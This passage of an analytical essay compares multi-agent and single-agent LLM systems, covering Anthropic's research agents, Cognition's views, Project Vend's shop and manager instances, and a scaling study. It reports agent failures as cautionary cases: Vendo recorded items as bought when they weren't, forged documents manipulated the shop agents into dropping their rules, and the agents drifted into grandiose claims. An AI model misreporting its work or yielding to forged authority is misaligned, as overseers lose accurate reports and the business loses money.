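4. Each subagent sets itself a budget, from under five tool calls for a simple fact to 15 for a very difficult task. It searches, judges what it has found, chooses the next search and returns a condensed report. Its prompt warns that the harness will terminate it if it exceeds 20 tool calls or about 100 sources.
5. The lead agent reads the reports and decides whether they answer the question. If they don't, it starts more subagents or changes the plan. Its prompt tells it to stop once further research would add little.
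6. The lead agent writes the final report itself, without citations. The prompt forbids it to delegate this step.
7. A separate instance adds the citations. It must leave the text exactly as it is, and the harness rejects the result if a single character has changed.

Anthropic writes that the citation step ensures that all claims have proper sources, but the prompt doesn't let the citing instance guarantee this. The instance may cite a source only where it directly supports the claim, and it can't correct or delete anything. An unsupported claim therefore stays in the report uncited and looks the same as a claim that didn't need a citation. The subagents have instructions to flag speculation and conflicting sources, but no instance has the sole job of finding errors.

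### One question, two instructions

At first, the lead agent could give subagents tasks as short as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent then investigated the 2021 car chip shortage, while two others both researched 2025 supply chains. The table compares this short task with an example task on the same subject from the published prompt.

| | Vague task | Detailed task |
|---|---|---|
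| Subject | The semiconductor shortage | The semiconductor supply crisis and its status as of 2025 |
| Questions | Not stated | Current bottlenecks, capacity from new factories, geopolitical factors, and when supply will meet demand |
| Where to look | Not stated | Quarterly reports from TSMC, Samsung and Intel, three industry analysts, and government sites on chip policy |
| Preferred sources | Not stated | Original sources over news aggregators |
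| Tools | Not stated | Web search and page retrieval |
| What to return | Not stated | A dense report of facts, with dates and numbers where available |

The detailed task gives a year, which removes the ambiguity that led one subagent to research 2021. But it covers the whole question, so three subagents given this text would duplicate work by opening the same quarterly reports. The lead agent also has to divide the subject, for example by giving one subagent the manufacturers' plans and another the government programmes. Other parts of the prompt contain instructions to do this by giving each subagent one main objective and avoiding overlap.

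Neither task includes a stopping condition, which is in the subagent's own prompt instead. In an example from UT Austin course slides, the task itself limits the subagent to three sources and at most five claims, each returned with its web address and the exact supporting passage. The lead agent can use the passage to check a claim without repeating the search.

Anthropic doesn't report how much the detailed tasks improved the results, but it does report the effect of rewriting a tool's description. An agent tried a faulty tool dozens of times, then rewrote the description to prevent the mistakes it had made. Later agents with the new description took 40% less time to complete their tasks.

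### Too many subagents and a lead agent that waits

Early versions of the system started as many as 50 subagents for a simple question. Some agents searched endlessly for sources that didn't exist, or distracted one another with constant updates. The lead agent was poor at judging how much effort a question needed, so Anthropic instructed it in the prompt to use one agent with 3 to 10 tool calls for a simple fact, two to four subagents with 10 to 15 calls each for a direct comparison, and more than ten subagents only for complex research. The prompt reprinted by ArthurChiao sets a normal maximum of 20 subagents. It suggests, for example, using ten subagents to find the ages and birthplaces of the chief executives of 500 companies, with 50 executives assigned to each.

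Human testers found that the early agents consistently chose pages written to rank well in search engines over lower-ranked academic papers and personal blogs. A lead agent that reads only condensed reports can easily miss this bias, because a claim from a poor source reads much like a claim from a good one. Anthropic added guidance on source quality to the prompts, which helped.

The lead agent also had to wait for every subagent in a batch to finish before reading any results. Meanwhile, it couldn't redirect a subagent that had misunderstood its task, and the subagents couldn't coordinate with each other. Cursor's planner also had to wait for its slowest worker. In 2025, Anthropic expected to eventually let agents work without waiting for one another, but warned that this would make it harder to combine results and stop errors from spreading.

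Even with the waiting, running subagents and tools in parallel cut the time for complex questions by up to 90% compared with an earlier version of the system that searched one step at a time. Anthropic's *When to use multi-agent systems (and when not to)*, from January 2026, says that teams of agents often take longer than a single agent because they do so much more work, and that their main advantage is thoroughness.

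### Direction or extra computation

On Anthropic's internal research test, a team with Claude Opus 4 as lead agent and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 as subagents outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2%. This is presumably a relative gain, so if the single agent had scored 40, the team would have scored 76. Anthropic does not publish the scores or the number of questions. Its one example is a task that is unusually easy to divide, naming every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The team split up the list and found the answers, while the single agent searched slowly in sequence and failed.

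Extra computation could explain much of the gain. In Anthropic's data, a single agent typically uses about four times as many tokens as a chat, and a team uses about 15 times as many, so a team uses nearly four times as many tokens as a single agent. These are typical figures and may not match the runs on the internal test. A stronger model can't explain the gain, because most of the team ran on a weaker one.

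Anthropic also analysed why performance varied on BrowseComp, the test of finding obscure information on which Haiku improved with an Opus advisor. Token use alone explained 80% of the variance, and token use, the number of tool calls and the choice of model together explained 95%. Anthropic concludes that teams work mainly because they help use enough tokens on the problem.

This makes extra computation the most likely main cause of the 90.2% gain. But the 80% figure describes a correlation in a different test, so it doesn't mean that tokens produced 80% of that gain. Model quality also matters, since moving from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4 improved performance more than doubling Sonnet 3.7's token budget did.

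It is also hard to separate the effect of direction from the effect of extra computation here. A single agent with a limited context can't read four times as much, and a director is only one way to use the extra tokens. Four agents could each attempt the whole question, with a final instance merging their answers, or one agent could work through the parts in order, summarising each before starting the next. If either did as well with the same number of tokens, the director would have added nothing. Anthropic reports neither comparison. The director probably helps with a long list such as the board members, because undirected agents would look up many of the same companies. Separate attempts might do nearly as well on a question with one obscure answer. A later section covers experiments that control for computation.

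### Newer figures and a smaller gap

Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.6, released in 2026, scored 83.73% on BrowseComp in its best single-agent configuration and 86.57% as a team of agents. The team answered about 36 more of the 1,266 questions correctly, which reduced the number of errors by roughly a sixth. Anthropic had first published slightly higher scores, but lowered both after finding that some answers had come from leaked solutions.

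The gap is far smaller than the 90.2% improvement reported in 2025, but the tests differ. A system that already scores 83.73% can't improve by more than about 19%. BrowseComp questions also require finding a single obscure fact, which is less natural to divide among agents than researching a list of companies. Still, the result shows that a strong single agent can come close to a team on a demanding search test. Anthropic developed and tested both systems, so an independent comparison would be stronger evidence.

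Anthropic's advice has also become more cautious. Willison (2025) had wondered why anyone would run several prompts in parallel when one careful prompt usually gives something useful, but was persuaded by Anthropic's account in 2025. By January 2026 Anthropic was describing developers who had spent months building elaborate teams of agents, then found that better prompting of a single agent gave equivalent results. It says a team uses 3 to 10 times as many tokens as a single agent on equivalent tasks, compared with the 3.75 times implied by its earlier figures. The extra tokens are used to repeat context for each agent, exchange messages and summarise results. Anthropic's developer recipes now include instructions for pausing an agent session when it reaches a spending limit.

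### Cognition's argument against split contexts

The day before Anthropic's post appeared, Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, published the opposite advice. In *Don't Build Multi-Agents*, Cognition co-founder Yan (2025) argues that splitting a job among parallel agents makes the result fragile. He draws on the company's experience rather than on measurements.

His example is a copy of Flappy Bird, a game in which a bird flies between green pipes. A director assigns the moving background to one subagent and the bird to another. The first misinterprets the task and builds scenery that looks like Super Mario Bros., while the second builds a bird that moves nothing like the original. Another agent must then combine two parts that don't belong together.

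Yan's first principle is that agents should share their full history, including the actions they have taken. He argues that showing both subagents the user's original request is not enough, because a real request usually develops over a conversation, and the director may have read files and run tools before dividing the work. Any of those details can affect how a subagent should interpret its part.

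Even with shared history, subagents working at the same time can't see each other's work, so the bird and the background may still end up in different visual styles. His second principle is that every action involves small, unstated decisions, and decisions made separately can conflict. This limits what better instructions can achieve, because a lead agent can't settle a question in advance if it hasn't identified it.

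Yan recommends a single agent that works in sequence, so that every decision builds on the earlier ones. If the history becomes too long for the agent's context, another model can condense it into the important events and decisions, though he admits that this is hard to get right. The summary is also another handover, so the agent loses any detail the summary omits, just as a researcher lacks any detail the lead agent forgot to pass on.

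He supports the argument with an earlier case in which developers stopped dividing work between models. In 2024, many coding tools had a large model describe a change in words and a small model rewrite the file. The small model often made wrong edits because the description was slightly ambiguous. By 2025, it was more common for one model to both decide on the change and make it.

The first part of his argument applies to research too, since a subagent in the semiconductor example also misread its task. The second part applies less, because the lead agent can check a source if two researchers disagree about who sits on a company's board. If the bird and the background clash, somebody has to redo one of them. Research can still involve hidden decisions. If one subagent took board members from last year's annual reports and another took them from current websites, the combined list would mix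 two dates, and the lead agent might not notice.

In 2025 the two companies agreed more than the titles of their articles suggest. Yan accepted the subagents Claude Code had at the time, which mostly answered questions and didn't work in parallel with the main agent. Anthropic wrote that teams of agents were a poor fit for tasks in which all agents need the same context or depend heavily on one another, and that most coding has fewer parts that can be done in parallel than research does. In a session that September, covered in jxnl.co's *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025), Yan compared passing context between agents to a game of telephone. Anthropic made the same comparison in its own account, and suggested that subagents save long results to files and send the lead agent only a reference.

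### What both companies have built since

By 2026 each side had moved closer to the other's position. Anthropic now advises developers to divide work by the context it requires. Separate agents can research market trends in Asia and Europe, because neither needs to know what the other has found. The same agent should plan, write and test a feature. In one experiment, agents with the roles of planner, implementer, tester and reviewer used more tokens on coordination than on the work. The exception is an agent that only tests the finished result, since it needs to know little about how the others made it. Rajasekaran's tester fits this exception, but his separate planner goes against the general advice. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) recommends starting with the simplest arrangement that could work.

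In *Multi-Agents*, Yan (2026) still advises against several agents writing in parallel, but reports that Cognition now uses extra agents to advise or check a single writer. Its reviewer finds an average of two bugs in each change Devin proposes, and about 58% of them are severe. Yan doesn't report how many objections are false alarms. The reviewer works best when it hasn't seen Devin's context, which is an exception to his principle that agents should share as much context as possible. He thinks a model overlooks details when its context is long, and that a reviewer without the user's instructions is freer to question them. Devin, which has those instructions, then decides which objections to act on.

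Cognition also tried letting a small, fast model consult a larger one, much like Anthropic's advisor tool. The small model was bad at recognising when it needed help and deciding what to ask. The arrangement worked better with two strong models, each of which could take the work it did best.

The largest change is that Cognition now uses a manager Devin, which divides a large job, starts other Devins on the parts and coordinates them. Yan reports that managers gave overly detailed orders without enough context about the code. Agents also assumed that the Devins they had started shared their context, and those Devins didn't pass on discoveries that affected the others. Anthropic's lead agent, by contrast, gave tasks that were too vague. A lead agent can name useful research sources from general knowledge, but it has to read code before it can sensibly prescribe how to change it.

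Yan gives no success rates for the manager. The arrangement seems to conflict with his rule of a single writer, because several Devins presumably write code at once. The rule may still hold within each part of the job, in which case the result would depend on how cleanly the manager separates the parts.

The companies therefore agree on using parallel agents for searching and reading, a separate checker with a fresh context, and a single writer for closely connected code. It is less clear how far a director can divide the writing of a large project. Yan considers unstructured swarms of agents mostly a distraction, and notes that the best-known demonstrations with many agents had a simple test of success, which most software lacks. Anthropic reports that in a more recent project, 1,000 agents running a preliminary version of Claude Fable 5.2 and sharing a database reproduced a formal proof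 of Fermat's Last Theorem. That project also had a simple test, because a program can check a formal proof regardless of which agent wrote each part.

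## A manager model over a shopkeeper model

The lead agents in the previous section divided up a job and combined the results. A director can also act more like a boss, setting targets for another instance and approving its decisions. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a trial of this in a small shop in the company's San Francisco office, which an instance of Claude named Claudius had been running at a loss. Anthropic put another instance, named Seymour Cash, over Claudius as chief executive. The shop later made money, but Anthropic doubts that the manager was the reason.

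This is a developer's account of a demonstration that kept changing, but it includes figures for the manager's decisions and openly describes how badly some of them turned out.

### A shop run by one instance

The shop began in early 2025 as a small refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for payment. Claude Sonnet 3.7 chose the stock, set the prices and answered customers on Slack, a workplace messaging service. Andon Labs, a company that tests how well AI agents run businesses, stocked the shop and acted as the wholesaler.

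Claudius was good at finding suppliers but bad at making a profit. Anthropic reported that June that Claudius quoted prices for metal cubes without checking their cost, then sold them at a loss. Customers talked it into giving them discount codes and free goods, including a tungsten cube. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that sells online for $15, Claudius replied only that it would keep the request in mind. An employee questioned the 25% staff discount, since 99% of the customers were staff. Claudius agreed and announced a plan to end discount codes, but within days it was offering them again.

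Anthropic suspected that Claude's training as a helpful assistant had made it too willing to agree to requests. One possible remedy was to add a new instance as its manager. In Latent Space's *Reality*, a 2026 podcast interview, Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson says the manager had strongly worded instructions to always put profit first.

### Targets, approvals and reports

Cash had a tool for setting measurable objectives, such as selling 100 items in a week or making no sales at a loss. Claudius had to report to Cash in a Slack channel, where the two instances also discussed strategy. Cash told Claudius that all financial decisions needed its approval and that no price could have a margin below 50%. If margin means the share of the price left after paying for the item, an item that cost $10 had to sell for at least $20.

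The approval rule made Cash a critic with a veto. When a customer asked for special treatment, Claudius took the request to Cash, which granted or refused it.

Cash also tracked the targets. In one message, it praised Claudius for a day's revenue of $408.75, 208% of the target, and set a goal of $15,000 for the quarter. The shop had taken in $2,649.20, leaving $12,350.80 to go. Cash gave the remainder as $12,287.25, a harmless error that a short program would have avoided.

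### Fewer discounts, more refunds

After Cash took over, the number of discounts fell by about 80% and the number of items given away fell by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Cash refused more than 100 requests for lenient treatment of customers but granted about eight times as many.

Trading discounts for refunds can easily lose money, because a discount gives up only part of the price and a refund gives up all of it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that every item costs the customer $10 and that the shop used to give 100 discounts of 20% and 20 refunds. The discounts and the refunds would each cost $200 in total. With 80% fewer discounts and three times as many refunds, the discounts cost $40 and the refunds $600, so the total rises from $400 to $640. If the shop had started with only five refunds, the same changes would have saved it $60. Anthropic doesn't publish the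 original counts, so it's unknown whether the shop saved or lost money on the trade.

The counts also depend on how much the shop sold. If sales tripled over the same period, the share of sales ending in a refund did not change. Some of the refunds were presumably for orders that had gone wrong. Some of the 800 or so approvals may also have been sensible, but nobody seems to have judged them one by one. The approval rule could also have made Claudius less likely to offer discounts, which a count of requests doesn't measure.

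The timing supports Anthropic's view that the shop may have become profitable in spite of its manager. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes a deployment, apparently this one, in which a chief executive had supervised two operations agents for months. None of the company's agents had yet made a meaningful profit, even with regular human help. Steady weekly profits began only in October, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*. Anthropic had released Claude Sonnet 4.5, the better of the two models it used in this phase, at the end of September.

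Andon Labs saw no case in which an operations agent tried to overrule or bypass the chief executive, but Claudius could still get its way by persuading its manager, Cash. Co-founder Axel Backlund said on Latent Space that Cash was strict at first but made exceptions when Claudius described a customer's difficult situation. After enough messages, the two usually held the same opinion.

### An onion contract and a long night

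An Anthropic engineer asked Claudius to agree now on a price for a large quantity of onions in January. Cash endorsed the idea enthusiastically, looked up wholesale prices of $0.50 to $0.80 a pound, and drew up terms for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound. The customer would buy the onions elsewhere in January. The shop would pay the customer the difference if they cost more than $0.65 a pound, and the customer would pay the shop the difference if they cost less.

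Neither instance saw a problem, and both were ready to go ahead until another employee told them about the Onion Futures Act, which has banned such contracts in the US since 1958. Cash then cancelled the plan.

Few human shopkeepers would know about that law, so missing it is weak evidence of a blind spot specific to Claude. The terms were also bad business, which a manager told to maximise profit should have noticed. The shop would be betting on the price of onions without charging for the risk. It would owe the customer $60 if the price were $0.80 a pound, and the customer would owe it $60 if the price were $0.50.

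When left alone at night, the two instances sometimes exchanged messages until morning, and the subject drifted from business to "eternal transcendence". In one exchange, Cash wrote that $0 had become $527 plus an "infinite pipeline across 4 continents" in 12 hours and 47 minutes. Claudius called this the absolute pinnacle of achievement and counted 27 notes recording the journey. Anthropic compares these conversations to the "spiritual bliss attractor state", a pattern it had already described for the Claude 4 models.

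Andon Labs found that its agents used more grandiose language with one another than with customers, and that this language became more extreme over time. In a milder case, a customer suggested selling gym passes. An operations agent said the idea could bring in over $500 a month with zero risk, and the chief executive repeated both claims as though they were established, when it should have asked where the $500 figure came from.

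In a worse case, customers were waiting for refunds that only Andon Labs' staff could pay, and the staff didn't reply for a while. The chief executive model's reasoning filled with words such as "nuclear" and "apocalypse", and the model created many practically meaningless notes and tasks. Andon Labs warns that agents in this state can stop using their tools efficiently.

Petersson hypothesizes that the drift happens because the instances' own messages gradually fill their contexts and crowd out information from customers and suppliers. He thinks the instances then fall back on the agreeable manner they learned in training, however strict their instructions. This would explain why the problem was worst overnight, when there were probably few customers to interrupt. Anthropic eventually stopped the night-time conversations with more forceful prompts. A limit on the number of messages, like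 the one its guide recommends for critique loops, would at least have shortened them.

### The same model in both roles

Anthropic's explanation is that Cash shared many of Claudius's weaknesses because both ran on the same underlying model. The company had warned in its report on the first phase that several agents based on similar models might go wrong for similar reasons.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a later test in which 30 agents running on the same model started building a game at the same time, and 18 chose the same name for their branch of the code. Agents that differ only slightly in context and instructions are likely to make the same bad decisions.

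A manager model from another developer might not have been much stricter. The evidence on code review showed that different models often make the same mistakes, and sycophancy is common. Andon Labs had used six models in its vending machines by August 2025, including some from OpenAI, and described all its agents as very sycophantic. Nobody appears to have tested Anthropic's explanation by running the shop with different models as manager and shopkeeper.

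The shared conversation may also have mattered. Cash read Claudius's account of each request in a channel full of their earlier exchanges, so it lacked the independence of a reviewer working in a fresh session. A fairer test of whether Claude can manage Claude would use a new instance for each request, with only the item's cost, the price and the customer's reason in its context.

### Procedures, tools and a merchandise agent

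Anthropic says one of its most effective changes was a simple procedure that required Claudius to research the price and delivery time of a new product before replying to a customer who asked for it. Claudius's prices went up and its delivery estimates got longer, but both became more realistic. Anthropic compares such checklists to an organisation's memory, which keeps employees from repeating old mistakes.

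Better tools made the checks possible. Claudius gained a web browser for comparing suppliers, a system for tracking customers and orders, and an inventory that always showed what it had paid for each item. It could also send payment links to collect money before ordering. Anthropic still did not let it make payments itself, so a person had to be involved in every purchase.

The procedure and the tools gave Claudius facts from outside the conversation before it had promised anything. It could avoid selling at a loss by comparing its asking price with the purchase price. The manager's approval came after a customer had already argued for special treatment, and mostly added another opinion from the same model.

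Supervision by people seems to have worked better. Andon Labs describes an agent that offered everything for $1 during a promotion, including a Tesla Cybertruck. By its own estimate, the agent sold goods worth about $493,345 for $40. When questioned about whether this was financially viable, it asked Andon Labs for guidance and cancelled the orders. Andon Labs found that reminders about profit and feasibility from its staff or well-meaning customers helped keep agents on track. Cash was supposed to give the same kind of reminder but tended to give way when Claudius replied.

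A procedure is useful only if the agent has it in view when making the decision. Stan (2026) reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that Luna, an agent that manages a San Francisco shop for Andon Labs, dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had forgotten the staff policy it had written and first needed a reminder. A harness that inserts the relevant rule at each decision would not depend on the agent's notes.

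Anthropic also added an agent called Clothius to design and order T-shirts, hats and other merchandise, using its own set of tools. Many of these products sold well. According to The Decoder, T-shirts and stress balls had margins above 40%, though hats with the shop's name on them sold at a loss of 50%. Anthropic attributes the success partly to the clear division of labour, which left Claudius free to focus on food and drinks. As with the parallel researchers, each agent could do its part of the job without constantly consulting the other. But branded merchandise may be a better product than snacks, and Anthropic didn't try giving Clothius's tools to Claudius.

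These changes overlapped with the manager's time in charge, and so did several others. The table lists the main ones.

| What changed | How it could have raised profits without a manager |
|---|---|
| The model, from Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5 | Better judgement of prices and suppliers |
| Claudius's instructions | Fewer unwise discounts |
| Claudius's contexts, with separate branches for different Slack conversations | Less confusion between orders |
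| The products, with a merchandise agent and later a laser etching machine | Higher margins, even on some tungsten cubes |
| The locations, with a second machine in San Francisco and shops in New York and London | More customers |
| The customers, who grew tired of pressing for deals | Fewer requests for discounts |

Anthropic writes that there was no clean break between the two phases because it kept revising the system throughout. With shops in three cities, it could have required a manager's approval in one and not in another, or switched the requirement on and off in alternate weeks. It reports no such comparison, so better prompts and less persistent customers could also account for much of the 80% fall in discounts.

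### The newsroom trial

In late 2025 Anthropic let journalists at the *Wall Street Journal* try both versions of the system for about three weeks. Joanna Stern, who ran the machine for the newspaper, described the trial in a report that To Vima republished. The first version used Sonnet 3.7 and had no manager. It resisted persuasion from a handful of users, but once nearly 70 journalists could talk to it, they persuaded it to give away almost all its stock, and it ended more than $1,000 in debt.

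The second version used Sonnet 4.5 and had Seymour Cash as manager. Cash ended the free promotion, and for a while Claudius refused price cuts and special requests. Then a journalist presented forged company documents stating that the board had suspended Cash's authority and all for-profit sales. Claudius passed the message on to Cash, who accepted it after the two instances discussed it, and everything became free again.

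Both versions failed. The second succeeded for a while, but it had a better model as well as a manager, so it's unclear which of them helped. The episode does show that requiring approval from a manager that can't independently check who is on the board, or who may overrule it, protects the shop only until someone persuades the manager that the rules have changed. A fixed minimum price in the checkout program would have applied whatever anyone told the manager.

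Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that Claudius may have lost track of its goals as its context filled with instructions and conversations. Anthropic also said the model in the trial had fewer safeguards than the publicly available Claude models. The journalists were trying to break the system, so the trial provides little evidence of how it would perform with ordinary customers.

### Andon Labs' managers in 2026

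By mid-2026 the original pair was running on a newer Sonnet model. Backlund told Latent Space that Cash now handles new projects, such as selling a mystery box, while Claudius deals with daily requests. Claudius has also become better at avoiding low prices, so it has less need for a strict manager. Because Cash now has its own projects, its role is more like that of Clothius.

Coordination between the two is still imperfect. In one case, Cash told Claudius not to buy an item because Cash was going to buy it. Claudius had already started checking out and didn't see the message until the order was complete. Cash complained that this was the third time Claudius had ignored its orders. Preventing this requires a lock that lets only one instance place an order at a time, rather than a firmer manager. Backlund admits that Andon Labs has explored such arrangements too little.

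Andon Labs has moved on to larger businesses. Each of its shops and cafés has a lead agent that directs subagents for purchasing, customer communication and logistics, according to *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The lead agent at one café advertised for a barista, screened the applications, interviewed candidates by telephone and made offers. Petersson says he doubts humans could now run the original vending business much better. Neither he nor Lichtenberg gives profit figures or compares the teams with a single agent.

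Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) describes the San Francisco shop more simply, as one agent with $100,000, a company credit card and two human employees. Luna may have subagents, but the published accounts cover how it manages people, so they provide little evidence of how well one model supervises another.

Lichtenberg also reports a trial that suggests why a single agent might need help. About 25 journalists at *Fortune* asked an Andon Labs agent called Vendo to obtain supplies for a conference. With dozens of requests arriving at once, it lost track of several orders and recorded items as bought when they weren't. It ordered everything the night before the event, and the goods arrived just in time. Petersson said the agent does well with a single task but gets overwhelmed by a hundred at once. Giving each order its own instance would address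 that problem, and wouldn't necessarily require a chief executive.

Anthropic's game-building experiments are the closest thing to a controlled test of a chief executive. Groups of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to create an online fantasy game. Some groups were just told to form teams, some had prescribed roles, and some had one agent as chief executive, whose assignments the others had to follow. The prompts made little difference, and all three produced bad games that were too fast for people to play and very hard to understand. But with results this poor, a modest benefit from good management would be hard to detect.

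## Teams of instances compared with a single instance

Most of the systems described so far added instances alongside other improvements, so their results can't show how much the extra instances contributed. Controlled experiments have found that teams can help a great deal with work that divides into separate parts and do badly when each step depends on the one before. Debate between instances rarely beats a vote among independent answers from one model.

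### What a fair comparison holds equal

A fair comparison gives the team and the single instance the same model, tools, prompts and budget. The budget is the hardest to equalise because it could mean total tokens, thinking tokens (those used to reason before answering), money, elapsed time, independent attempts or tool calls. No experiment can match all six, so *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) recommends choosing which to match before looking at the results.

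A team and a single model can sometimes be compared without equal token budgets. Suppose a team scores 70% with 20,000 tokens. If a single model scores 72% with 14,000 tokens by voting over its own answers, the team arrangement has gained nothing. If the single model scores only 68%, the comparison is inconclusive, because it might have passed 70% with the other 6,000 tokens. Showing that a team helps therefore requires comparing it with a single model that has at least as large a budget.

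Debates cost more than the number of calls suggests, because the agents also read one another's answers. If K agents answer in T rounds, and each reads the others' latest answers from the second round on, the debate uses as many tokens as

KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r

independent answers, where r is the written answer's share of the tokens in one attempt (the prompt makes up the rest). Five agents in three rounds make 15 calls. If r is 0.2, the reading adds the equivalent of 8 more, so the fair rival is a vote over 23 answers. An experimenter who allows only five votes, because the debate has five agents, gives the debate more than four times the budget.

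### Five arrangements on six benchmarks

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with four kinds of team. The later version of the paper covers 260 configurations, each combining a model, a benchmark and an arrangement. The models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The five arrangements were:

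- Single agent: one instance takes up to ten steps.
- Independent: three agents work in parallel without communicating. The harness joins their outputs without comparing them or taking a vote.
- Centralized: an orchestrator divides the work among three agents, reviews what they return and combines it, in up to five rounds.
- Decentralized: three agents exchange arguments for three rounds and try to reach a consensus.
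- Hybrid: an orchestrator directs the agents, who can also send one another a limited number of messages.

The table shows the single agent's average success rate and the relative change with a team.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Centralized team | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | +80.8% | Centralized, +80.8% | Independent, +57% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | +0.2% | Decentralized, +9.2% | Independent, −35% |
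| Workbench (office tasks) | 62.9% | −1.2% | Decentralized, +5.6% | Independent, −11% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 52.2% | −3.1% | Hybrid, −2.1% | Independent, −14.9% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4% | −19.2% | Independent, +1.7% | Centralized, −19.2% |
| PlanCraft (planning in Minecraft) | 56.8% | −50.3% | Hybrid, −39.1% | Independent, −70.0% |

The changes average −0.3% but vary very widely between tasks. One PlanCraft task was to make a wall from diorite, a type of stone. A single agent looked up the recipe, moved six blocks of diorite into place and crafted the wall. A centralized team split the work, assigning the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third. Looking up the recipe took little time and every agent could already see the inventory, so only the third agent had anything useful to do.

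In financial analysis, a single agent searched the news and then company filings, but made little progress on either. The team's agents worked at the same time on news and regulation, filings, and the effects on the company's operations, and the orchestrator combined their findings. Anthropic's parallel researchers were also suited to this kind of job.

In financial analysis, independent agents with no coordination or checking raised success from 34.9% to about 55%, while a centralized team directed by an orchestrator raised it to 63.1%. The independent agents therefore achieved about seven tenths of the centralized team's gain.

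Extra computation may explain some of the rest. Kim and colleagues write that every arrangement had the same total budget, averaging 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt, but their other figures are hard to reconcile with this. The centralized team took 27.7 turns on average and the single agent 7.2. The paper reports 67.7 successes per thousand tokens for the single agent and 21.5 for the team. The units can't be right if one attempt takes thousands of tokens, but because both succeeded about equally often overall, the ratio implies that the team used about three times as many tokens.

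If the teams used more computation than the single agent, their losses on PlanCraft are even stronger evidence against teams, and their gain in financial analysis is weaker evidence for them. The experiment also didn't include a vote over repeated attempts by one agent, so it can't show whether a team is the best use of the extra tokens.

### The 45% threshold

Kim and colleagues conclude that teams bring little or negative return once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. They derive the threshold from an equation fitted to all their results. In that equation, the effect of adding agents is proportional to

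0.040 − 0.236 × b

where b is the single agent's success rate, measured in standard deviations from the average. The effect is zero when b is 0.17, which corresponds to a success rate of about 45%. The threshold is imprecise, because the 95% confidence interval for the first number runs from −0.074 to 0.155.

The paper calls this saturation its most robust finding, but it bases that claim on a statistical test of a different coefficient. That coefficient passes the test, but it shows only that teams and single agents alike do better on tasks where a single agent does well. The saturation coefficient, −0.236, has a p-value of 0.004 in the simple analysis and 0.105 in an analysis that allows for correlation between results on the same benchmark. With only six benchmarks, the second analysis is a strict test, so saturation may still be real.

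The results for individual models fit the threshold well. On SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, the best of the four teams beat the single agent in all nine cases where the single agent had solved less than 45% of the tasks, but in only one of the eight where it had solved at least half. However, each result comes from just 20 tasks, and chance would produce part of this pattern, because a single agent's score is easier to beat when bad luck has lowered it than when good luck has raised it, especially for the best of four teams.

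The threshold also has exceptions. On Workbench, the single agent already succeeded 62.9% of the time, but decentralized teams still did slightly better.

Teams improved the scores of three newer models on BrowseComp-Plus, where each model alone scored at or below the threshold. The best team raised GPT-5.2 from 45% to 48%, Gemini 3 Pro from 36% to 50%, and Gemini 3 Flash from 34% to 48%. All three models have the same score on the study's general index of ability, so that index was a poor predictor of how much a team would help.

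### How well the equation predicts

To test the equation, Kim and colleagues divided the configurations into five groups, fitted the equation to four and predicted success rates in the fifth, repeating this until they had predicted every group. The predictions accounted for about 37% of the variation in success rates (cross-validated R-squared of 0.373).

Very little of this comes from measurements of how the teams worked. A simpler equation that uses only the model's ability, the number of tools and the number of agents already reaches 0.360. The full equation adds measures such as overhead and redundancy, but it gives each arrangement the same value for a measure on every benchmark. The equation therefore can't distinguish the effect of overhead, for example, from other differences between the arrangements.

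A developer may care more about which arrangement to choose than about the exact success rate. The equation correctly identified the best arrangement for 87% of held-out configurations, compared with 20% for random guessing and 54% for a version based only on the model's ability. Those configurations came from benchmarks that the researchers had also used to fit the equation. For all three newer models, it wrongly predicted that the hybrid team would do best.

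The first version of the paper covered 180 configurations and four benchmarks. Google's announcement, *Towards a science of scaling agent systems* (Kim and Liu, 2026), uses the figures from that version. The table shows what changed when the researchers added SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench.

| | First version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Configurations | 180 | 260 |
| Benchmarks | 4 | 6 |
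| Cross-validated R-squared | 0.513 | 0.373 |
| Saturation coefficient | −0.408 | −0.236 |
| Coefficient for the penalty on tasks with many tools | −0.330 | −0.096 |
| Best arrangement chosen correctly | 87% | 87% |
| Prediction for a benchmark left out entirely | R-squared of 0.89 | Described as a challenge |

The extreme results, in financial analysis and PlanCraft, hardly changed, but the general rules became weaker. The last row matters most to a developer with a new kind of task. Kim and Liu write that the model finds the best arrangement for 87% of "unseen tasks", which overstates what the later results support. The comparisons on each benchmark are more reliable than the equation meant to connect them.

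### What error amplification measures

In the study's best-known figures, independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times and centralized teams 4.4 times. Kim and Liu describe amplification as the rate at which one agent's mistake carries through to the final result. The paper defines amplification differently and uses two measures of it.

The task-level measure is the team's failure rate divided by the single agent's, so a value below 1 means the team failed less often. On PlanCraft, independent agents failed 83.0% of the time and the single agent 43.2%, a ratio of 1.9. In financial analysis, the centralized team failed 36.9% of the time and the single agent 65.1%, a ratio of 0.57. Kim and colleagues put the typical ratio at about 1.1 to 1.3.

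The figures of 17.2 and 4.4 come from the trace-level measure, which estimates how much extra work coordination failures cause. The researchers base it on the tokens in each run's records but give no formula. The measure can't be a ratio of failure rates, because the single agent failed on about 53% of tasks overall, so no team could fail even twice as often.

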